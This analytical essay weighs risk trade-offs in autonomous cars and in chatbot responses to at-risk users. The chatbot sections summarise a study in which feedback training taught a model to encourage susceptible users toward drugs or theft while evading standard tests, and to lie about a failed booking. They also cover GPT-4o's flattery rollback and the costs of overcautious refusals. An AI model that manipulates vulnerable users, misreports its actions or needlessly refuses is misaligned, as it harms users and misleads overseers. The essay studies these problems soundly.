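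A memorandum that Ford sent to the US safety regulator in the 1970s shows how much depends on L. Ford estimated that preventing fuel fires after rollovers would cost $11 for each of 12.5 million cars and light trucks, or about $137 million. The change would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burn injuries and 2,100 burned vehicles. Ford valued each death at $200,000, a figure that came from the regulator. The total benefit was $49.5 million, so the change failed the test. At the 2015 value for a death, preventing the deaths alone would be worth about $1.7 billion, while the cost after inflation would be roughly $730 million, so the change would pass.

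When journalists published the memorandum, many readers were appalled that Ford had put a price on burning to death. Some of that anger was about the low price, and some was about having a price at all. A company can draw the wrong lesson and avoid writing its trade-offs down, even though its car designs will still involve them.

Courts also judge one accident at a time, after it has happened. Kirchmair makes a similar point about criminal law, using a case that the German jurist Josef Kohler invented in 1915, in which a driver can't stop in time and can choose only whom to kill. Kohler thought the driver should certainly not be punished, but excusing a driver who had a fraction of a second to react doesn't settle what a programmer with months to think should choose. A court that is considering one cyclist's injury also won't easily notice that a software update made every pass slightly riskier.

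### What people say they want

*The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, reports six online surveys of almost 2,000 US residents. In the first, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, average approval of the sacrifice was 23% when it would save only one pedestrian.

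These answers suggest a surprisingly low weight for pedestrians. Someone who would sacrifice one passenger for ten pedestrians need only count each pedestrian as a tenth of a passenger. Most people would not make that sacrifice for one pedestrian, which suggests that they count a pedestrian as less than a passenger, or that they dislike having the car swerve to kill its own occupant. The second explanation is quite plausible, and the answers don't show which is right. If the first is right, the majority's weight lies between 0.1 and 1, and the German decree would overrule it by requiring at least 1.

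The same people were less keen to buy the car they admired. They rated how likely they were to buy an automated car on a scale from 0 to 100. The median rating was 59 without government regulation and 21 if the government required cars to minimise deaths.

The Moral Machine, an online game whose results Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, was far larger. It collected almost 40 million decisions from more than two million people in 233 countries and territories. Each player saw two possible crashes and chose who should die. The strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones, while pedestrians were only about 10 points more likely to be spared than passengers.

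The preference for the young is the opposite of what the injury model implies, and German law forbids acting on either. Players also tended to spare people of higher social status, which hardly anyone would defend as a rule for cars. Kirchmair cites Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine researchers, as saying that they included such personal features to show how dangerous it would be to rely purely on public intuition.

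The sample was huge but not representative, since people chose to play. The game also forced them to choose between victims. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added an option to treat both sides equally, most people chose it when the victims differed in personal features such as age and sex. Kirchmair notes that people still preferred to save the larger group. That preference is therefore a much better candidate for a rule than the preference for saving the young.

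Real cars rarely choose between certain deaths, so surveys about risk are more relevant. Björn Meder and colleagues' *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (2019) reports two experiments with 1,638 people. In the first, a car could either brake in its lane or swerve, and both options carried a known or unknown probability of collision. People's judgements changed with the probabilities, but many regarded staying in the lane as a reasonable default even when it didn't minimise the expected loss. A planner that simply adds up weighted harms gives no such preference to staying in the lane.

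For *The Risk Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl showed a representative sample of people in Germany interactive pictures of everyday traffic and asked how an automated car should drive. People considered more than avoiding collisions, and were willing to take some risk themselves to benefit other road users. This suggests that the conflict between what people approve of and what they would buy may be weaker when they face a small risk instead of certain death. But the participants were only moving a car on a screen, and they may accept less risk for others when their own children are in the back seat.

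### Can a majority choose the weight?

There is a reasonable case for consulting the public, because everyone on the road is affected by the result and a rule that most people find repellent may keep safer cars off the market. Kirchmair thinks ignoring well-designed studies would be a mistake, but that they can't decide the matter alone.

The main problem with voting is that the majority may not bear the risk. Suppose 70% of voters usually drive and 30% usually walk or cycle, and each person prefers the weight that suits them. The drivers could set a weight of 0.5 for everyone outside a car just because there are more drivers. Children, who are among the people detectors most often miss, couldn't vote.

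Public opinion is also the wrong way to settle facts. If a pedestrian is five times as likely as an occupant to die in a collision, that doesn't change because people polled prefer a ratio of 2. A defensible procedure would take the harm weight from injury data, exclude weights that would violate rights or the law, and consult people about what is left, mainly the priority weight. Pedestrians, cyclists and disabled people should have a larger say in that consultation than their share of the population. Surveys could then show whether a weight of 1.5 is acceptable, though they probably can't show that 1.5 is better than 1.4.

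### What the makers reveal

The public can object to a weight only if it knows about it. In the best-known disclosure, which was unintended, Christoph von Hugo of Mercedes-Benz said in October 2016 that a car should save the person inside it. The German ethics commission had held its first meeting days earlier. After an outcry, Daimler, the parent company, said that he had been misquoted and that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh the value of human lives.

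That reply ruled out an explicit ranking of lives but didn't explain how the cars would divide risk in ordinary driving. Kirchmair calls the 2022 decree's rule on occupants the "Mercedes rule" and traces it to the original remark. That careless remark therefore did more to bring about a binding limit than any weight a manufacturer had published.

In September 2016, US regulators issued voluntary guidance that invited companies to describe how their cars handled ethical conflicts. It also recommended that companies develop these methods openly, with input from vulnerable road users and others. The version that replaced it a year later left out the item on ethical conflicts. The German commission also wanted transparent guidance on programming, with review by an independent body, but the 2021 Act doesn't require companies to publish their weights.

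Companies have some legitimate reasons for secrecy. Competitors could copy a published planner, lawyers could quote a cost matrix to a jury without its context, and pedestrians might step out in front of cars they knew were especially cautious. None of these reasons prevents a company from showing its trade-offs to a regulator in confidence.

The regulator would learn little from a list of training weights, because their effect can fade during training. It would learn more from the finished system's misses and false alarms for each type of road user, and from how much extra risk to an occupant the planner accepts to reduce the risk to a cyclist. If the planner accepts one extra unit of risk to the occupant only when this removes at least two from a cyclist, it gives the cyclist's risk half the weight of the occupant's, even if the company says it doesn't weigh lives.

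## Chatbots: at-risk users and typical users

Chatbots involve a similar trade-off between misses and false alarms, and OpenAI has published some of the numbers for it. An at-risk user is someone more likely than most to suffer serious harm from a bad answer, such as a child or a person in a mental health crisis. A chatbot may contribute to a death if it treats such a person like everyone else, but treating everyone as at risk would give many people worse answers for no benefit.

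The comparison with driving is imperfect because at-risk users are harder to identify than pedestrians. A camera can usually show that someone is on foot, but a chatbot has little to go on except what people type, and many people hide how they feel. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29 after telling the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that she had kept from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. Other people hide such thoughts from the chatbot too.

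The at-risk user is also the person the chatbot is meant to serve. A car that slows down for a pedestrian does not harm the pedestrian, but a chatbot that refuses to talk to someone in distress may take away the help they came for.

### Training on approval

Developers adjust chatbots to produce replies that people rate highly. They often pay raters, but users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for free. Suppose 98 of 100 users approve of honest advice, and the other two approve only when the chatbot encourages whatever they already want to do.

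| How the chatbot replies | Approval, 98 typical users | Approval, 2 susceptible users | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly to everyone | 100% | 0% | 98% |
| With encouragement to everyone | 0% | 100% | 2% |
| With encouragement to the two, honestly to the rest | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the model can't tell susceptible users from typical ones, training it on average approval favours honesty with everyone, which also protects the susceptible users. If it can tell them apart, it scores best by giving the susceptible users harmful advice.

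In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model would learn to do this. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate the replies. After each round of conversations, they trained the model towards replies that got a thumbs-up and away from those that got a thumbs-down.

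In the therapy scenarios, users described a temptation such as drugs, violence or theft. The susceptible users had background descriptions implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they approved when it encouraged them to give in. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them while still giving the others appropriate advice. This also happened when the descriptions didn't indicate that the susceptible users were gullible.

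Standard tests did not reveal the problem. On public tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original. Adding safety examples improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data.

Removing conversations that another language model judged harmful often helped more, but it had a side effect when the chatbot had to book tickets with a faulty tool. Instead of learning to lie that it had made the booking, as it did without the filter, the model learned to talk users out of the trip.

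All the users were simulated, and the susceptible ones were probably easier to recognise than real susceptible people, so the 2% is not an estimate of how many people are in danger. But the incentive in the table doesn't depend on the simulation, and Williams and colleagues also found that feedback training made larger models from another family more harmful.

OpenAI saw a related problem among real users in April 2025 and withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering. It later said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's changes had probably weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. The incident supports the finding that user ratings can reward flattery, but it isn't evidence of targeting, because the model flattered users generally.

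### How many users are in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave these estimates for ChatGPT.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The categories overlap. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI warns that all the estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

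Even a small share of ChatGPT's users is a lot of people. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculates that 0.15% of about 800 million weekly users is 1.2 million people a week. By September 2026 ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, so the same share would be more than 1.5 million.

OpenAI also reported large improvements from an update to GPT-5. In more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automated grader rated 91% of the new model's replies as meeting the company's standards, up from 77%. The figure rose from 27% to 92% in difficult conversations about other mental health problems, and from 50% to 97% in those about emotional reliance. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies.

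The improvement on suicide would barely have changed an average over all messages. If the failure rate on the 0.05% of messages that show signs of suicidal thinking fell from 23% to 9%, the overall failure rate would fall by only 0.007 percentage points. (Failure rates in real use are different, because OpenAI chose test conversations likely to go wrong.) A separate test for at-risk users is therefore essential.

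These scores measure agreement with OpenAI's definition of a good reply. When clinicians judged whether replies were desirable, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so a score of 91% doesn't mean 91% of the replies would satisfy any given psychiatrist. The company estimated that failures in real conversations about suicide had fallen by 65%, but it didn't publish the starting rate, so readers can't work out how many remain.

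Single messages can also be misleading. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates meant to recognise risk that emerges gradually. A question about medication may be harmless by itself but alarming after an hour of talk about hopelessness. A test made up of isolated questions would miss the difference.

### What caution costs

Suppose 0.15% of conversations involve an at-risk user. A cautious policy prevents harm in 80% of those conversations but wrongly restricts 5% of the rest, and each wrongful restriction does 1 unit of harm. In 100,000 conversations, the policy prevents harm in 120 of the 150 that involve at-risk users and wrongly restricts about 4,990 others. It prevents more harm than it does if each harm prevented is greater than about 42 units.

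If a wrongful restriction only wastes time, the case for caution is very strong. At ten minutes each, the 4,990 restrictions would cost about $11,000, using the earlier US government value of $13.30 an hour. The earlier government value for preventing a death is $9.4 million, so the policy would be worth its cost even if only one in 100,000 at-risk conversations would otherwise have led to a preventable death.

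The break-even figure depends on what the developer counts. OpenAI's 0.15% is a share of weekly users, not of conversations. Using OpenAI's 0.05% share of messages instead, with the same error rates, raises the break-even figure to about 125 units. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because restricting one message probably does less harm than restricting a whole conversation.

Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms when the problem is rare. OpenAI gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people flags about 100 healthy people for each sick one. OpenAI therefore accepts some false alarms. It had already said in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT sometimes failed to block harmful content because its classifier underestimated the severity, and that the company was adjusting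 the thresholds.

Caution can also harm at-risk people. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* cites a survey of 499 US adults who had ongoing mental health conditions and had used chatbots. Almost half used them for mental health support, mainly because they were accessible and affordable. If a chatbot refuses to help these people, some of them may have no other source of support.

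Suppose the restriction in the example causes each of the other 30 at-risk users as much harm as it prevents for each of the 120. The net number protected falls from 120 to 90, and the break-even point rises from 42 units to about 55. If the restriction harmed as many at-risk users as it protected, no level of severity could justify it.

What the chatbot does when it suspects a crisis therefore matters a lot. If it answers as usual and adds a helpline number, it might make the answer worse for other users by only 0.1 units instead of 1. Even if this prevents harm in only 40% of at-risk conversations, it is worthwhile when the harm exceeds about 8 units. Similarly, a car that detects a doubtful shape can slow down without braking fully. But a helpline number alone won't help someone who has already decided not to call.

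### Guessing a user's age

Age is easier to estimate than distress, and OpenAI now uses it to decide how cautious ChatGPT should be. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model estimates whether a user may be under 18 from how long the account has existed, when the person is usually active, how they use the service and what age they gave. If the user may be under 18, ChatGPT restricts material such as graphic violence, romantic role play and depictions of self-harm. It also applies these restrictions when the estimate is uncertain or information is lacking.

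This default puts more weight on treating a child as an adult than on treating an adult as a child, which seems right. But the post gives no error rates, so readers can't tell what the trade-off is. Suppose 10% of a million accounts belong to teenagers, and the model flags 90% of the teenagers and 5% of the adults. It would then put 90,000 teenagers and 45,000 adults in teen mode and leave 10,000 teenagers with the adult version.

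Adults wrongly placed in ChatGPT's teen mode have a reason to correct the mistake, while teenagers who get the adult version usually don't. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that a new prediction can move someone into teen mode even if they previously had the adult version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that adults placed in teen mode may have to send an official ID or a selfie video to an outside company to get out. Adults who do this lose some privacy as well as convenience, and those who won't keep the restrictions.

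In August 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* announced a fuller version of teen mode, with study tools and more alerts to parents. OpenAI also added tests for under-18 users to its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, an outside evaluation published by the campaign group Common Sense Media, covers more than 4,000 prompts from before and after the launch. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer a teenager to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases in which the testers thought it should have.

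Accounts registered to adults never switched to teen mode during many days of testing, even when the testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. The testers were imitating teenagers, so this doesn't show how often the system misses real ones.

Parents also received no alerts when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts. The only two alerts came from accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), which also reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts.

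If the alerts depend on a long history, as the Youth AI Safety Institute suspects, the reason may be to avoid alarming parents over one ambiguous message. For a similar reason, Uber made its test car wait before braking. But waiting makes little sense when the first message is explicit.

The institute wants teenagers to stay off ChatGPT until it is safer. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) argues against bans in general by comparing them to keeping an earlier generation off the internet until 18. It says nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. That is a good argument for some access, but it doesn't justify missing a quarter of crisis referrals.

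### Autonomy and privacy

In the worked example, about 42 of every 43 people the cautious policy protects or restricts are not at risk. Most are adults who can decide for themselves what to read. A novelist researching an overdose or a widow asking how her husband died may reasonably resent a reply that treats her as a danger to herself.

Paternalism is easier to defend when a person's choice doesn't reflect what they would want in a calmer state. Someone in a suicidal crisis may be glad a week later that somebody intervened, whereas an experienced climber planning a dangerous route is making a choice that others wouldn't. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its chatbot Claude to behave, says that Claude can express concern when a legal activity is very dangerous, but should respect the person's decision. A short message, however, may not reveal which kind of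 person sent it.

More information would help, but getting it means monitoring private conversations. *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, from the Pulitzer Center, describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* said the company might involve law enforcement in rare cases when a user under 18 is in acute distress.

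Users who know about such measures may stop confiding in the chatbot, and may lose the one place where they were willing to talk. Suppose a fifth of the 150 at-risk users hide their distress because they fear a call to their parents or the police. If the policy can protect only users who show signs of distress, it now protects 96 instead of 120, and the break-even point rises to 52 units.

Asking people in advance avoids some of this. OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact, who may be notified if the user seems to need support. Users can then accept some false alarms in exchange for help in a real crisis, much as patients can choose how many needless tests to risk. But the people who most need a contact may be the least likely to name one.

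### One reply for everyone who might ask

Anthropic tells Claude to imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and to look for the best reply to all of them. Anthropic argues that Claude's replies are more like policies than individual choices because so many people ask similar questions. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would use the answer to harm others. Claude can answer other requests even if most senders mean harm, because the answer would do little damage or would greatly help the other senders.

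To apply the expected-cost rule to a group of possible users, suppose 1,000 people ask about the maximum safe dose of a painkiller, and two of them are at risk. A plain answer is worth 1 unit to each of the other 998 and does *H* units of harm to each of the two. If the only alternative is to refuse, refusing is better when *H* is above 499.

A third reply gives the dose and adds a few careful words about safety and where to find help. Suppose this makes the answer worth 0.95 units to each of the 998 and halves the harm to the two. It is then better than the plain answer when *H* is above about 50, and better than refusing when *H* is below about 948. Between those values, the developer can choose this reply without knowing exactly how bad the harm is.

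Anthropic recommends something close to this when Claude is deployed as a general assistant and receives a sensitive medical question. Claude should probably give the information, perhaps with a message about safety and mental health in case the user is vulnerable. If the business running the service warns that its users may be emotionally vulnerable, Claude should be more cautious and will probably decline. Anthropic also lists vulnerability among the factors that affect how much weight to give a possible harm, and warns that an unhelpful reply is never automatically safe.

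The document doesn't quantify any of these factors. That leaves room for judgement but makes the policy hard to check, because two models could both follow it and draw the line in very different places. Anthropic prefers judgement to rigid rules partly because rules can backfire. The Decoder reports Anthropic's example that a rule to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional could make Claude more concerned with following the procedure than with helping.

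A policy based on who is likely to send a message can change who sends it. The essay *Open problems with Claude's constitution* objects that people will find out which claims get them an answer, such as being a nurse, and tell others. Suppose ten of every 1,000 people who claim to be nurses are at risk. If another 50 at-risk people learn that the claim works and start making it, the at-risk share rises from 1% to 5.7%. The essay concludes that the rule has to work even when users largely know what it is. This is a strong objection to trusting a bare claim, but a weaker one to the careful answer to the painkiller question, because nobody needs to lie to get that answer.

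### Telling the grader who is asking

A safety test can also give the grader information about the user. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, collected replies to questions about health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals in those fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A high-vulnerability client might combine heavy debt with a chronic illness and no one to ask for help. A language model then graded the same replies for safety on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once for a particular client.

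The replies scored about 5 (safe) for a generic user and 5 to 6 for low-vulnerability clients. For highly vulnerable clients, they scored about 3 (somewhat unsafe).

The chatbots hadn't received the profiles, so Kempermann and colleagues then added one, three or five facts about the client to each question. With more facts, scores for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score for a generic user. The facts the professionals considered most relevant were nearly the same as those ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention, so it made little difference which list was used.

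The main weakness is that Kempermann and colleagues didn't check the grader against human experts. A grader given details of a client's debts and illness may lower the score partly because the client sounds fragile, regardless of what is in the reply. The study also used only three profiles for each level of vulnerability in each topic. I trust the direction of the result more than the size of the two-point gap.

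*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) defines the problem more narrowly. It calls a response unsafe for a specific user if the response is safe for the general population but creates a risk for a particular group. To count as safe, a model has to recognise the risk and refuse to give that response. This standard would identify a model that gives a fasting plan to someone with an eating disorder, but it doesn't require the model to offer anything useful instead. A developer who relied on it alone could end up with a chatbot that turns at-risk people away.

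### Training for the least satisfied group

Two methods from 2024 apply worst-group training to people's preferences. Developers commonly train a reward model to predict which of two replies people will prefer, then train the chatbot to get a high reward from that model. A single reward model mostly reflects the majority's preferences. MaxMin-RLHF, from Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues, sorts raters into groups with similar preferences, fits a reward model to each group, and trains the chatbot to raise the reward for whichever group has the lowest.

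Group robust preference optimisation, from Shyam Sundhar Ramesh and colleagues, trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a reward model. It requires a group label for each comparison, and gives more weight to groups whose preferences the chatbot currently fits worst.

Both methods can help a minority that wants something different from most users, such as simpler explanations, but they could be dangerous for people who approve of replies that harm them. In the example of 98 typical and two susceptible users, the susceptible group's approval rate is 0% if the chatbot is honest with everyone, while both groups' rates are 100% under the targeted policy. A method that maximises the lowest group's approval would therefore choose the targeted policy.

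The result is also bad if the model can't tell the groups apart. Typical users approve only of honest replies and susceptible users only of encouraging ones, so the method would do best by giving each kind of reply half the time, for an approval rate of 50% in both groups. Ordinary training on the average would have kept the chatbot honest with everyone.

Developers can avoid this by scoring responses on what is good for users instead of what users approve of, for example as judged by clinicians who know the user's circumstances. Honest advice would then score well for both groups, and worst-group training would penalise a model that encouraged the susceptible users. The training would need enough expert ratings for a group that may be 2% of users or fewer. Getting enough is harder when clinicians disagree as often as they did in OpenAI's tests.
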